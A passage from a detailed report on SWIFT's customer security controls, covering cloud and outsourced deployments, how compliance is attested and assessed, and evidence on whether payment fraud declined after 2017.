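| Message queue | Alliance Message Hub | Nothing listed |
| Database | Alliance Message Hub | Nothing listed |

These rules are tighter than SWIFT's guidelines, which allow machines in the zone to communicate freely. In this design, an intruder who took over the gateway could not open a connection to the database. But the example has no rule that lets the back office deliver its payment orders, so the bank must add one. A security group also allows all outgoing connections by default, and a bank that left this unchanged would break SWIFT's ban on "allow any" rules.

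AWS advises banks to keep administrators off the servers except in an emergency. An automated process builds each server from a prepared image with the SWIFT software already installed, and the bank makes changes by building a new image. When administrators need access, they use Session Manager, an AWS service that opens a command line on the server in a web browser. AWS says this removes the need for a jump server. A bank that prefers one can use a virtual desktop that accepts connections only from the corporate network.

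For logging, the design uses CloudTrail, which records the commands that people and programs give to AWS, and AWS Config, which reports when a setting changes. GuardDuty looks for signs of intrusion. Among other things, it checks lookups of internet names, because malware can hide stolen data in them even when the network has no other route out. CloudTrail records that an administrator opened a session but not what the administrator typed, so the bank has to set up separate recording for that.

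### The cloud console as a way in

A cloud customer manages its machines through the provider's console, a website with a programming interface behind it. The console works from outside the private network, so the zone's firewall does not protect against someone who has the right permissions there. An intruder with an administrator's role in the SWIFT account could:

- open a command line on the messaging server with Session Manager
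- rewrite the security groups
- copy a server's disk and read the copy on another machine
- alter the image from which the bank builds its next server

Control of the console gives much the same power as control of the hypervisor in a bank's own data centre, so console logins need at least as much protection as server logins.

AWS's design is weakest on this point. For separation from the bank's general IT services, AWS refers back to its advice to use a separate account. A separate account is a strong boundary between machines, but it does not determine where its administrators log in. AWS also suggests Control Tower, a service for managing many accounts together, which it says "centralizes identity and access management". If the bank connects that central login to its corporate directory, as large companies commonly do, an intruder who controls the directory can take on an administrator's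 role in the SWIFT account, even though the network is separate.

This conflicts with SWIFT's v2022 guideline that firewall administrators should not depend on the corporate login. In AWS the security groups are the firewall, so anyone who can edit them in the console is a firewall administrator. A bank could meet the guideline by creating separate console logins for the SWIFT systems, each with its own second factor. It would also have to protect the AWS account that manages all its others, because that account's administrators can by default gain access to the accounts created under it.

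Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has a similar weakness. For a bank that runs its own Alliance Access there, Microsoft recommends two subscriptions, which are roughly equivalent to AWS accounts: one for the SWIFT software and one for the connection to SWIFT's network. Subscriptions can share a directory in Entra, Microsoft's cloud login service, and a bank that uses Microsoft's office software normally has such a directory for its staff. The directory's chief administrators can give themselves access to every subscription that relies on it. The bank would need a second Entra directory to separate the logins as well as the machines.

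The cloud provider's own staff are a further risk. AWS says its virtualisation system has no administrative access, which would rule out tampering by an employee. A bank cannot test this claim itself and has to rely on auditors' reports.

### Leaving the connection to someone else

Some banks have SWIFT host only part of the installation. With Alliance Remote Gateway, the server that links a bank to the network is in SWIFT's operating centres, while the bank keeps full control of Alliance Access, according to Microsoft's *Deploy and run SWIFT Alliance Remote Gateway with Alliance Connect Virtual*. This spares the bank some work but would have made little difference in Dhaka, where the thieves tampered with Alliance Access. With Alliance Cloud, SWIFT also hosts the messaging interface. The bank still runs a smaller component that connects its payment systems to that interface, and Microsoft's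 *SWIFT Alliance Cloud on Azure* again recommends a separate subscription for this component.

SWIFT says that when a user connects through a service bureau, the provider handles most of the implementation, under a specific SWIFT audit, and the user has to secure its connection to the provider. Bottomline tells its bureau customers that it keeps its SWIFT systems completely separate from its corporate network, enforces password rules through Active Directory, and requires a second factor from both customers and its own staff. It offers internal audit reports as assurance. Customers have to keep their file-transfer link to the bureau separate from other traffic and regularly review which of their employees can use the service.

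The customer also decides how much authority to give the bureau's staff. In its policy for users who connect through such partners, SWIFT warns that making a partner's employee a "security officer" gives that person wide authority to act in the user's name. Alliance software has two such officers, left and right, who together control the operators' accounts. If the bureau's employees hold both positions, the two-person rule does not protect the customer from collusion inside the bureau. Bottomline notes that v2026 now names these officers' accounts as privileged.

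Outsourcing removes many of a bank's controls if the bank uses a service bureau's interface, but a bank that only rents a server for its own SWIFT components keeps the full set. According to BDO's *SWIFT Customer Security Programme*, a bank that moves its own components to another company's machines keeps the same architecture type. BDO's guide to v2026, however, states that a user who outsources will most likely be type A4 or B. The two statements are compatible if the second refers to users who give up their own interface and use the provider's.

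### What inspectors and assessors find

The best count of failures comes from India and concerns the supervisor's own rules, not SWIFT's. The Reserve Bank of India assessed 50 major banks on its directions for SWIFT payments, sent notices to 49 of them and in early 2019 fined 36. The fines ranged from 10 million to 40 million rupees and added up to 710 million, about $10 million. Each bank had broken one or more of the main directions:

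- Payment messages should come straight from the bank's accounting system, without staff creating them in the SWIFT software.
- Different people should work in the accounting system and in SWIFT.
- The bank should compare SWIFT's logs with its own accounts.
- Payments above a set amount need an additional approval.
- The bank should promptly check the balances of its accounts at other banks.

These rules cover how orders enter the zone and how a bank would detect a false one, so the count does not cover firewalls or directories. It does show that large banks were still missing basic safeguards three years after the Dhaka theft. Citibank received one of the five highest fines, and State Bank of India, JP Morgan Chase and Deutsche Bank were also fined.

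For the CSP itself, assessors have mostly published lists of common faults without saying how often they found each one. They also sell help with these faults. In its 2021 assessments, BDO most often found impractical incident plans, unsafely stored hardware tokens and late reviews of access rights. Elevate Consult lists shared administrator accounts, inconsistent use of a second factor, slow patching and unsupported operating systems. It adds that most findings come from missing or outdated evidence rather than missing controls, so a poor result does not always mean that a system is open to attack. Accenture found that banks forgot to include outside suppliers in the assessment and that some did not know they needed one.

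Neither BDO nor Accenture mentions an unmaintained zone directory, though late access reviews are one sign of such neglect. KPMG made the most specific finding about firewall rules, at Bangladesh Bank, where the problem was missing approval rather than old rules left in place.

### Small banks and the risk of sharing a provider

*Weak bank messaging system increases security challenges*, in The Financial Express, reports that former SWIFT directors have said the cooperative worried less about its customers' security when most of them were large banks with good defences. Many smaller banks in emerging markets have joined since the 1990s. A small bank needs almost the same zone as a large one, because the number of firewalls, directories and separate roles it needs depends little on how many payments it sends.

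Staff are harder to find than equipment. Even Bangladesh Bank, a central bank, advertised three times for an expert to lead its cyber security unit without finding a suitable candidate, The Business Standard reported. According to Bonik Barta, its officials told the review committee that they were short of skilled technical staff, and a single SWIFT payment takes five officers in different roles. A commercial bank with only a few IT staff could not fill these roles and still have cover for holidays and illness. BDO also found that smaller customers in particular had trouble with incident plans.

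The usual answer is to outsource to a service bureau, which can spread the cost of specialists over many customers and leaves each customer with fewer machines to protect. But an intruder at the bureau may be able to send payments on behalf of all its customers.

Control 2.8 deals with this risk from the customer's side. The v2022 text on Securitm requires the provider to protect critical outsourced work at least as carefully as the bank would. SWIFT made the control mandatory for all architecture types in 2024, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2024*. The bank has to list its suppliers, decide which do critical work, assess the risks regularly, put security terms in the contracts and obtain evidence that suppliers meet them.

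Small banks can find it difficult to get documents about a service bureau's controls. BDO reports that this was one of the main concerns of clients who used a bureau, and a bank that provides a tiny share of a bureau's income has little power to insist. Other suppliers may face less scrutiny than bureaus do. SWIFT's *CSP outsourcing agent requirements baseline* defines an "outsourcing agent" as a company that hosts, installs, operates or maintains SWIFT components for a user. The audit firm Schellman writes that these agents should have their own secure zone, but those who cannot fully isolate their SWIFT work may meet a reduced set of requirements. SWIFT does not necessarily require an independent assessment of outsourcing agents. A small bank that hires a local IT company to run its servers may therefore get less assurance than one that uses a bureau.

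Under Control 2.8, each bank also judges only its own risk. A hundred small banks could each be right that a bureau is safer than a server they cannot staff, but by sharing one bureau they would create a target far more valuable to a thief than any one of them. SWIFT's audit of the bureau can address that danger better than separate supplier reviews by each bank, because SWIFT can see how many users depend on the same provider.

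## How compliance is assessed and attested

SWIFT relies on its users' yearly attestations instead of inspecting their secure zones itself. Since 2021, someone independent of the people who run the controls has had to check each attestation. Other banks and supervisors can see whether a user complies, and SWIFT leaves most of the enforcement to them.

### One cycle, from July 2025 to December 2027

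Users file their attestations in an online application called KYC-SA, short for Know Your Customer Security Attestation. "Know your customer" is the banking term for the checks a bank makes on those it does business with, and users can look up each other's attestations in the same application. The cycle for CSCF v2026 overlaps with those before and after it:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | SWIFT publishes v2026 |
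| July to December 2025 | The bank attests to v2025 and plans its changes for v2026 |
| January to June 2026 | The bank makes the changes and may begin its independent assessment |
| July to December 2026 | KYC-SA accepts attestations to v2026; the bank completes the assessment and files by 31 December |
| 2027 | Counterparties and supervisors rely on the v2026 attestation until the bank files its next one, in the second half of the year |

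A bank is always attesting to one version of the security controls while preparing for the next. A new user must attest before it goes live on the network, according to SWIFT's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation*.

SWIFT's *Adjustments to the Customer Security Controls Framework (CSCF) cycles* (2020) explains that a user must recheck which architecture type and controls apply to it before filing. A bank could then discover that a new payment script has made it type A4.

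A user's counterparties, the institutions with which it exchanges messages, can see whether the user has published an attestation. Deloitte notes that they can ask to read the details and that the user decides whether to let them. SWIFT shows supervisors any shortcomings in compliance in a separate application that updates in real time, so they do not need to ask.

### From the user's word to an independent check

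At first SWIFT accepted each user's own statement of its compliance. In a SWIFT announcement carried in Finextra's *Swift publishes policy guidance for self-administered customer security controls* (2017), Stephen Gilderdale, who ran the programme, said the aim was to "create momentum" for better security. Euromoney's *Swift customers step up to standards* (2018) reported that users did not have to comply fully by the first deadline, at the end of 2017.

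SWIFT planned to require an independent assessment from 2020 in order to "enhance the overall integrity of attestations". During the pandemic, banks were busy keeping their services running and had put some technical changes on hold, so SWIFT postponed the requirement to mid-2021. As a result, users could attest without an independent assessment for four rounds, from 2017 to 2020.

A user can still file an attestation without an independent assessment, but SWIFT then counts the user as non-compliant, according to SWIFT's *Independent assessment*. The one exception is for users that only receive messages, which SWIFT excused from the yearly assessment in 2022. An intruder who breaches such a user cannot order payments over SWIFT, but could still do harm by forging or deleting incoming messages.

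### Who counts as independent

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". The first is the people who run the systems and their security, including the chief information security officer. The second is the risk and compliance departments, and the third is internal audit. The assessor can come from the second or third line, from a team the bank puts together for the purpose, or from an outside firm. SWIFT's *Perform an Independent Assessment* also allows mixed teams and treats all these options as equally valid.

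Assessors may not assess their own work or controls they helped design. They need experience of assessing security against a recognised standard such as PCI DSS or ISO 27002, and the lead assessor must hold a professional certificate, such as Certified Information Systems Auditor. The attestation must name the department or firm that did the assessment and may also name the lead assessor.

An internal auditor costs less and knows the bank's systems, so may be quicker to spot an undocumented file transfer. But the auditor works for the same management that wants a clean result. SWIFT has advised banks to give assessors and control owners separate reporting lines, but has not required it. An outside firm's weakness is that the bank chooses and pays it. BDO, for example, sells both assessments and help implementing controls, and a bank that buys both has to make sure that nobody assesses their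 own work.

A bank with a handful of IT staff is unlikely to have a qualified security assessor who had no part in building its secure zone, so it will usually have to pay an outsider. A large banking group can train one internal team to assess the whole group.

### An assessment is less than an audit

SWIFT asks only for an assessment, which costs less and takes less time than an audit, according to SWIFT's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022). An assessment is a higher-level review with looser rules on testing and reporting. An audit covers a past period, follows professional auditing standards and tests whether the controls worked throughout, as BDO explains.

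An assessment may not show whether staff have followed the rule on hardware tokens throughout the year. An assessor can establish that the bank has a safe for its tokens, a register of who holds them and an instruction to unplug them after use. An auditor would also pick dates from the past year and look for evidence that staff had followed the instruction on those days. A bank that started its register a week before the visit might pass the assessment, but it would have no evidence to show an auditor for the rest of the year.

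Some assessors exceed the minimum. Deloitte writes that many organisations struggle to prove the "operational effectiveness" of their controls, which is closer to what an auditor would test. Two banks with the same KYC-SA status may therefore have undergone quite different assessments.

### Using last year's assessment again

A bank does not need a full assessment every year. BDO lists four conditions that a control has to meet before the bank can rely on the previous year's finding:

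- The earlier assessment used the previous year's version of the framework or a newer one.
- It did not itself rely on an older assessment or on another auditor's report.
- The new version of the framework does not materially affect how the bank implements the control.
- Neither the control nor the bank's SWIFT systems have changed materially.

The assessor also has to agree to the reuse, and a bank cannot reuse an assessment two years in a row. If it relies on its 2025 assessment in 2026, SWIFT requires a full one in 2027. The third condition rules out reuse in 2026 where v2026 has extended the requirements, for instance to middleware servers that a bank's 2025 assessment did not cover.

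Reusing an assessment saves money but can leave counterparties with old information. Suppose an assessor examined a bank in July 2025 and the bank relied on that work for the attestation it filed in December 2026. Another bank could still be viewing that attestation in December 2027, almost two and a half years after the last independent check of the controls.

Banks can also use reports written for other purposes, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor gives an opinion on a service provider's controls. Such reports are useful to a bank that depends on a cloud company it cannot inspect. The report has to cover the relevant SWIFT controls, and the period it examined must have ended no more than 18 months before the bank attests, according to BDO.

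### Assessments ordered by SWIFT

SWIFT picks some users each year for a compulsory assessment by an outside firm. Deloitte describes the selection as random, but adds that SWIFT is more likely to pick users it considers high-risk, such as those that do not comply. The assessment must cover at least all the mandatory controls that apply to the user's architecture type, and is due by 31 December of the year in which SWIFT requests it.

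Random selection matters most for catching false attestations, because a bank that wrongly declares full compliance looks like a low risk, and its answers would give SWIFT little reason to choose it. The deterrent effect on such a bank depends on its chance of being picked, and Deloitte does not give the number of users selected.

### Certified assessors

The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024), a report by SWIFT's lead overseer, notes that some assessments in the first rounds of independent assessment exceeded their intended scope or budget. It attributes these problems mainly to the "inconsistent quality" of assessors' work and a lack of standard reports. Users had asked for a list of assessors they could trust.

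SWIFT introduced a certification programme for assessors in mid-2023. Assessors must pass an exam, and SWIFT gives them report templates and estimates of the effort required, and monitors their work. It lists certified outside firms in a public directory. A bank can also have its own staff certified, but they do not appear in the directory. KYC-SA shows when either kind of certified assessor did the work behind an attestation, so a counterparty can take that into account.

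Banks may still use assessors who are not certified. The overseer's complaint about quality is also a reason to be more cautious about the attestations for 2021 and 2022, because nearly all of them relied on assessments done before the certification programme began.

### What happens to a user that falls short

SWIFT reserves the right to report a user to its supervisor on any of five grounds:

- It has no valid attestation.
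- It does not comply with the mandatory controls.
- It has not had an independent assessment.
- It connects through a service provider that does not comply.
- It has not completed an assessment that SWIFT ordered.

Some users, such as industrial companies that send their own payment orders, have no financial supervisor. If these users failed to attest, the 2017 policy allowed SWIFT to report them instead to the institutions they exchanged messages with, according to Finextra.

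Users stay connected if they declare a gap but breach their contract if they file nothing, so even a bank with serious gaps has a reason to report them. According to BDO, SWIFT will tell the bank's supervisor about the gaps. Deloitte writes that a non-compliant bank can expect more questions from new partners and delays in expanding its services.

### How many users attest

SWIFT often announces that a certain share of users have "attested to their compliance". The phrase is misleading, since an attestation can also report that a user does not comply. The rates below count attestations, whatever they declare:

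| Year | Users with an attestation | Those among them with an independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89% | Not required |
| 2019 | 91%, later 93% | Not required |
| 2021 | 89% | 94% |
| 2022 | 87% | 96% |
| 2023 | 86% on 31 December; 94% in SWIFT's annual review | 93% |
| 2024 | 94% | 91% |

The 2017 figure comes from Euromoney and the year-end 2023 figure from the National Bank of Belgium. The newest rates are in SWIFT's *Annual review 2024*, and the others are also SWIFT's own.

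The apparent rise from 87% in 2022 to 94% in 2024 may reflect the date of the count more than users' behaviour. For 2023, the National Bank counted 86% on the day of the deadline, while SWIFT reported 94% in a review that includes data from as late as March 2024. Neither organisation explains the difference, but late filing would account for it. Something similar seems to have happened with the 2019 round, for which SWIFT first announced 91% and later 93%. In the figures known to date from the deadline itself, the rate fell from 89% in 2021 to 86% in 2023.

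The share of attestations with an independent assessment has also fallen, from 96% in 2022 to 91% in 2024. The exemption for users that only receive messages could account for some of this fall. The fall is harmless if the exemption accounts for all of it, but the published rates do not separate exempt users from those that ignored the rule.

### The users behind the percentages

The National Bank of Belgium is the only one of these sources to say how many users declared that they met every mandatory control. At the end of 2023 SWIFT had about 11,800 users. The bank reports that 86% had a valid attestation, "with 84% indicating compliance with all mandatory controls". The wording leaves open whether the 84% refers to all users or only to those that had attested, which makes a large difference:

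| Users at the end of 2023 (rounded) | If 84% of all users | If 84% of those that attested |
|---|---|---|
| No valid attestation | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| Attested, but with at least one gap | 240 | 1,620 |
| Total not declaring full compliance | 1,890 | 3,280 |

If late filing explains SWIFT's higher rate for the same year, more than 900 of the 1,650 filed within a few months, and about 700 still had not filed.

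Of the users that attested, 93% had an independent assessment. The banks' own staff did about half of these assessments, roughly 4,700, and outside firms did the rest. About 700 users attested without an assessment. On the first reading of the 84%, more users declared full compliance than had an assessment, so at least 470 of these 700 declared it without independent confirmation. Some of them may have been exempt.

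Users whose attestations were backed by an independent assessment sent 99% of SWIFT's messages, so nearly all the large banks that send most of the traffic take part. About 2,400 users sent the remaining 1%. SWIFT carried 47.6 million messages a day in 2023, so these users sent an average of about 200 each per day.

A bank that sends few messages can still be worth robbing. Bangladesh Bank, for example, made only 50 to 200 foreign payments a day. The traffic figure measures how much of SWIFT's ordinary business comes from users with an assessed attestation, but the number of users is a better guide to how many poorly checked ways into the network a thief could look for.

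### How accurate the attestations are

The most direct evidence comes from Deloitte, which carried out more than 200 assessments in 2025. It found that 80% of large financial institutions failed at the first attempt, and 10% still failed when reassessed after making fixes. Deloitte's statement that the 80% "weren't compliant with any assessed controls" much more likely means that each failed at least one control than that each failed all of them, since one unmet mandatory control is enough to make a user non-compliant.

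Deloitte sells these assessments and does not say how many large institutions are among its clients, so the 80% is a rough indication at best. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the high rates of declared compliance. New rules cannot explain much of the discrepancy, because v2025 added no mandatory controls. Either the institutions' systems had changed since their last attestation, or the assessors had become stricter, or some of the earlier attestations were wrong. Deloitte favours the first explanation and says that previously compliant institutions often have new gaps a year later. Missing paperwork probably explains part of the rest, since most findings in Elevate Consult's experience concern evidence.

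Whichever explanation is right, a bank that fails its assessment in September has been out of compliance for some time, while other banks could see only its old attestation that it complied. The assessment still helps, because most of these institutions fixed their gaps before they filed, whereas a user that self-attests has no assessor to point out its gaps.

If the overseer's 84% refers to all users, only about 2% of those that attested in 2023 reported any gap, far below the 10% of Deloitte's large clients that still failed after repairs. That would suggest that many users overstated their compliance. If the 84% refers only to users that attested, 16% reported a gap, and there is little reason to suspect overstatement. Large institutions also have more systems, and so more to fail on, than a fund manager that connects through a web browser.

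The assessments that SWIFT orders would provide better evidence, since each compares an outsider's findings with what the user had declared. The share of randomly chosen users for whom the two disagree would give an error rate for the whole network. The National Bank of Belgium says the overseers have asked SWIFT to refine and extend the figures it reports on the programme.

### Is it enough to be seen?

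One argument for leaving non-compliant banks connected to SWIFT is that disconnection would hurt their customers, because a bank that is cut off can hardly pay for their imports or receive money from abroad. In a small country, a single disconnection could do more damage than most thefts. Disconnection would also penalize banks for reporting honestly, since a bank that admitted a late review of its access rights would lose its connection while one that hid a missing firewall would keep it. Independent assessment makes such failures harder to hide, but about half of the assessors work for the bank they assess.

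Other banks can also apply pressure in proportion to the risk by setting lower limits, asking for a phone call before large payments or closing the account. The New York Fed put this kind of pressure on Bangladesh Bank, but it acted on what it knew from the theft and did not need information from KYC-SA.

For banks with no such history, the attestations matter only if others read them and act on them. SWIFT reported a "notable uptake" in counterparties' use of the data in 2022 but gave no figure. Counterparties may see the same "non-compliant" status for an unprotected network and for a sound one that has not been independently assessed. They need the user's consent to find out which it is.

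Supervisors can force a bank to act, as the Reserve Bank of India did with its fines. The overseers hoped that supervisors would use the attestations to decide which banks to inspect and what to look for. But SWIFT had trouble identifying which authorities to connect to its application for supervisors, partly because some countries have several. The National Bank of Belgium reports that even the authorities that did connect used the data less than expected. That was an early finding, and Deloitte wrote in 2026 that regulators were taking more interest, again without giving figures.

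Visibility is therefore likely to work well on a large bank with many foreign partners and an active supervisor. It puts much less pressure on a small bank whose supervisor never opens the application, and small users make up most of those without an attestation. SWIFT could press them harder without disconnecting them, for example by automatically ordering an outside assessment of every user that misses the deadline. On the 2023 figures, this would require as many as 1,650 assessments on top of the 4,700 that outside firms already carried out, an increase of about a third. A user that ignored the deadline might also ignore the order, and SWIFT would again have to report it to the same supervisor.

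## Whether payment fraud fell, and why

The evidence that the controls stop thefts, as opposed to evidence that users comply with them, is encouraging but thin. Thieves kept sending false orders from banks' SWIFT systems for about two years after the controls came out in April 2017. Known cases then became rare, and SWIFT told its overseers that users had reported none since the start of 2021. However, several other changes in the same years could account for part of the fall.

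### Thefts after April 2017

The sums below come from the banks and from press reports at the time, and some were provisional.

| Bank | Date | Ordered through SWIFT | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan | October 2017 | About $60 million | Under $500,000 |
| NIC Asia Bank, Nepal | October 2017 | $4.4 million | $580,000 |
| City Union Bank, India | February 2018 | About $1.9 million | At most $1.4 million |
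| Banco de Chile | May 2018 | About $10 million | About $10 million |
| Cosmos Bank, India | August 2018 | About $2 million | At most $2 million |
| Bank of Valletta, Malta | February 2019 | €13 million | €13 million, less what the bank got back |

The Taiwanese case comes closest to testing the advice on separate directories. Intruders planted malware in the bank's network and sent money to Sri Lanka, Cambodia and the United States. They also released ransomware, probably to keep the bank's staff busy. BAE Systems found that the program that spread the ransomware contained the names and passwords of two accounts in the bank's Windows domain. The thieves therefore had working accounts in the corporate directory, but it is not publicly known whether those accounts also gave access to the SWIFT servers.

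In Nepal, the thieves struck during a festival holiday. Investigators reportedly found that staff had used the computer reserved for SWIFT for other work, which removes most of the benefit of a dedicated computer. At City Union Bank, the thieves disabled the printer that produced confirmations, much as happened in Dhaka, and staff discovered the fraudulent payment orders the next day. At Banco de Chile, malware disabled thousands of computers while the fraudulent orders went out.

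Cosmos Bank lost about $13.5 million, most of it through cash machines in 28 countries after thieves tampered with the system that approves card withdrawals. SWIFT's controls do not cover that system. Bank of Valletta noticed the false payments the same day and shut its branches, cash machines and website while it tried to reverse them.

The first two thefts happened before any user had to attest, so they are little evidence of whether the programme works. The other four came after the first deadline, but attestations are not public, and none of the four banks has published its own. Apart from the detail about NIC Asia's computer, no public account describes how far any of the six banks had separated its SWIFT systems.

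The table is incomplete. In January 2018 thieves tried to send about $110 million from Bancomext, a Mexican state bank, to South Korea, and that March somebody sent false SWIFT messages from Malaysia's central bank. Both banks said they lost nothing.

### Insiders at Punjab National Bank

The largest fraud of the period did not involve malware. In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, one of India's biggest state-owned banks, disclosed that staff at a Mumbai branch had issued false guarantees worth about $1.8 billion, a figure it later raised to more than $2 billion. Under the guarantees, Punjab National would repay other banks' loans to companies belonging to two jewellers. Staff sent the guarantees over SWIFT for years without entering them in the bank's accounting system, so its books did not show what it owed.

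A separate directory would have made no difference, because the senders had valid SWIFT logins. The two-person rule did not help either. Investigators accused a deputy manager and a junior colleague of working together. Automatically comparing the SWIFT log with the bank's accounts would probably have exposed the first false guarantee within a day or so. The Reserve Bank of India's directions require banks to make this comparison.

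### What SWIFT has reported

SWIFT's figures for the years after 2016 cover attempts more than losses. In April 2019 SWIFT reported that the typical false order had shrunk from more than $10 million to between $250,000 and $2 million. Four in five false orders directed money to accounts in East and South East Asia. About 70% were in US dollars, though thieves were using European currencies more than before.

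Thieves may have chosen smaller orders to avoid detection, not because they had become less capable. A payment of $500,000 attracts less attention than one of $20 million, and thieves had seen thirty large orders stopped in New York. At $2 million each, it would take more than 470 messages to order as much as the Dhaka thieves did, so the change probably lowered the total too.

Two years later SWIFT announced that the yearly sum targeted by attackers had fallen by a factor of three between 2016 and 2020, and that it now recovered "the vast majority" of those funds. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the announcement does not give the underlying sums. In 2016 thieves tried to transfer about $951 million from Bangladesh Bank alone. If SWIFT counted that attempt, attackers still targeted at least $317 million in 2020, and one extraordinary case accounts for much of the fall. If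 SWIFT left it out, the improvement is more impressive. The announcement also omits figures for the years in between, which would show whether the decline was steady.

The claim about recoveries fits the known cases better. Far Eastern recovered more than 99% of the money the thieves tried to transfer and NIC Asia about 87%, though Banco de Chile recovered a smaller share.

The strongest evidence in the programme's favour is in the National Bank of Belgium's 2024 report. SWIFT had told its overseers that customer incidents were declining, and since the start of 2021 users had reported none in which a fraudulent message went out over the network. The overseers considered this record a success and expected SWIFT to keep improving the programme. The finding covers at least three years and about 11,800 users, but it relies on what users told SWIFT, and the overseers do not describe any check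 of their own.

### Since the 2024 report

It is uncertain whether the record still holds. SWIFT's annual review for 2024 reports the programme's results as attestation rates, not incidents. The article by Goret, de Guzman and three colleagues at the National Bank, in *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*, discusses the new law on SWIFT's oversight but not thefts from SWIFT's users.

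The fraud count depends on how an incident is defined, as a later case shows. In September 2024 Uganda's central bank sent companies in Japan and Britain about $15 million that was meant to repay international lenders. Ugandan prosecutors charged finance ministry officials, alleging that the payee details had changed before the orders reached the central bank. If so, the bank's systems worked as designed, but the orders they received from the proper source were already false. SWIFT might reasonably not count this as a fraudulent message, even though the money went to the wrong recipients.

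The second case involved more money than left Bangladesh Bank's account. On 4 November 2026 the French banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa announced that a cyberattack had cost it about €100 million. The figure was provisional and the bank was trying to recover the money, according to Boursorama's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa* (2026). According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the attackers used the bank's own account to make fraudulent transactions with other financial institutions and may have converted the proceeds into cryptocurrency, but customers' accounts were untouched. Le Monde Informatique's *Crédit Mutuel Arkéa victime d'un piratage de 118 M€* gives a specialist investigator's higher estimate of €118 million.

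That description resembles the Dhaka theft, in which the thieves also took the bank's own money rather than its customers'. But a French bank can pay other banks through European euro payment systems as well as by SWIFT message, and it is unclear from the early reports which route the attackers used. If they used SWIFT, the run of years without an incident has ended.

### Thieves with better targets

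The group that US prosecutors blame for the Dhaka theft found another source of money at about the time the controls took effect. In 2021 the US Department of Justice accused Park and two other North Koreans of trying to steal more than $1.2 billion from banks between 2015 and 2019 by hacking into their networks and sending false SWIFT messages. The indictment covers the Taiwanese and Maltese thefts. It also accuses the three of taking $75 million from a Slovenian cryptocurrency company in December 2017.

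Cryptocurrency suits such a group because no correspondent bank queries a misspelt name and nobody can recall a completed transfer. The FBI blames North Korea for the theft of about $620 million from the Ronin network in 2022 and about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The Bybit theft brought in more than the group had tried to take from banks in five years.

If thieves switched to cryptocurrency, thefts would have fallen even at banks that had done nothing to improve their security. The programme may still have contributed, since thieves may have switched partly because banks had become harder to rob. It is not possible to separate the two causes by date, because the first attestations were due in the same month as the Slovenian theft, when cryptocurrency prices were near a record high.

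Other criminals have moved to payment systems that SWIFT does not run. In mid-2025 thieves took roughly $140 million from Brazilian institutions through C&M Software, a company that connects smaller banks to the country's instant payment system. Police said an employee had sold his login for less than $3,000. SWIFT's figures would not include such a theft, however they were compiled.

### Screening, recalls and receiving banks

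Besides changing its customers' security, SWIFT gave banks new ways to detect and stop fraudulent payments. From the end of 2016 it offered them a daily report of their own messages, sent by a separate route so that malware on the messaging interface could not alter it. In 2018 it added Payment Controls, which screens outgoing payments for unusual features, and it has since made payments in transit easier to stop and recall.

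SWIFT later added AI to the screening, which now compares payments with patterns in pseudonymised data from billions of transactions. SWIFT offered the new version from January 2025, according to FF News' *Swift to Launch AI-Powered Fraud Defence to Enhance Cross-Border Payments* (2024), too late to explain the fall to 2020 or the clean record from 2021 to 2023. In its 2024 review, SWIFT reported that the service had gained more than 1,000 customers since December 2024, which is under a tenth of the institutions on its network. The older version could have contributed earlier, particularly at the small and medium-sized banks that used it.

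Receiving banks also had reason to be more careful. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC one billion pesos, about $21 million, for its part in the Bangladesh Bank case. Four-fifths of false orders went to one part of the world, so greater caution at a fairly small number of banks there could have stopped a large share of the money.

Recalls and checks by receiving banks happen after an order has left the sender, so they reduce losses but not the sums that thieves try to take, except by discouraging attempts. This makes them a good explanation for SWIFT's high recovery rate, but they are unlikely to explain an absence of fraudulent messages. Screening is harder to classify because it may hold a false order before it reaches another bank, and SWIFT's report to the overseers does not specify how SWIFT counts orders held this way.

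### Thefts that nobody reports

A bank that loses money has reasons to keep quiet, as Bangladesh Bank did for almost a month. Banco del Austro in Ecuador lost about $12 million to false SWIFT messages in January 2015. SWIFT learned of the theft only in 2016, after Banco del Austro had sued Wells Fargo, the American bank that paid the orders.

Thefts have since become harder to keep secret. A bank that wants its money back has to ask other banks, which are also SWIFT users, to stop the payments. Large thefts, such as the one at Arkéa, tend to become public within days. Under-reporting is more plausible for small thefts and for attempts that the bank itself caught, because nobody outside needs to know about them. It could make the number of incidents look too low without hiding another theft on the scale of Bangladesh Bank's.

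### How to tell the explanations apart

The clean record is hard to credit to the controls alone, because it includes users that did not comply with them. At the end of 2023, between 16% and 28% of users did not declare full compliance, and the proportions were similar in the two previous years.

Suppose thieves had kept sending false messages from five banks a year, the number of such cases named above for 2018, and the controls protected only those users that met all of them. Without the programme, the expected number of incidents over three years would be 15, with 2.4 to 4.2 of them at non-compliant users. If incidents are independent, the chance of seeing none at those users is *e* to the power of minus the expected number, which is about 9% for 2.4 incidents and 1.5% for 4.2.

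The calculation is rough, because a non-compliant bank may have met all the controls but one, or lacked only an independent assessment, and many of these users are small and may not interest a thief. Still, non-compliant users seem to have had fewer thefts than their own security would explain. Unless some thefts went unreported, either thieves had largely stopped trying this method or something outside the users' own networks protected them.

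Better data could separate the possibilities:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls at the sending bank | Intruders still get into office networks but seldom reach the SWIFT systems, least often at compliant users | Investigations of intrusions, matched with each user's attestation |
| Screening and recalls | Thieves still send false orders, but fewer succeed | Counts of orders sent, held, recalled and lost, by year |
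| Checks by receiving banks | Losses fall most where receiving banks tightened their checks | Recovery rates by destination |
| A move to cryptocurrency | Attempts fall at compliant and non-compliant users alike | Attempts by known groups, on banks and on cryptocurrency firms |
| Under-reporting | Other banks, insurers and police know of cases that SWIFT does not | A comparison of their records with SWIFT's |

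SWIFT already holds much of this data, including each user's attestation for each control, users' incident reports and the results of the assessments it orders. An analysis of 2017 to 2020, when thefts still occurred, would be more useful than one of the years since, because a record with no incidents leaves nothing to compare.

No trial has isolated the effect of separate credentials. SWIFT introduced the secure zone, the second login factor and the rules on administrator accounts together, for every user, so no group of banks adopted one without the others. Attestation data would not help much, because a bank can comply with control 1.1 through a separate directory or some alternative.

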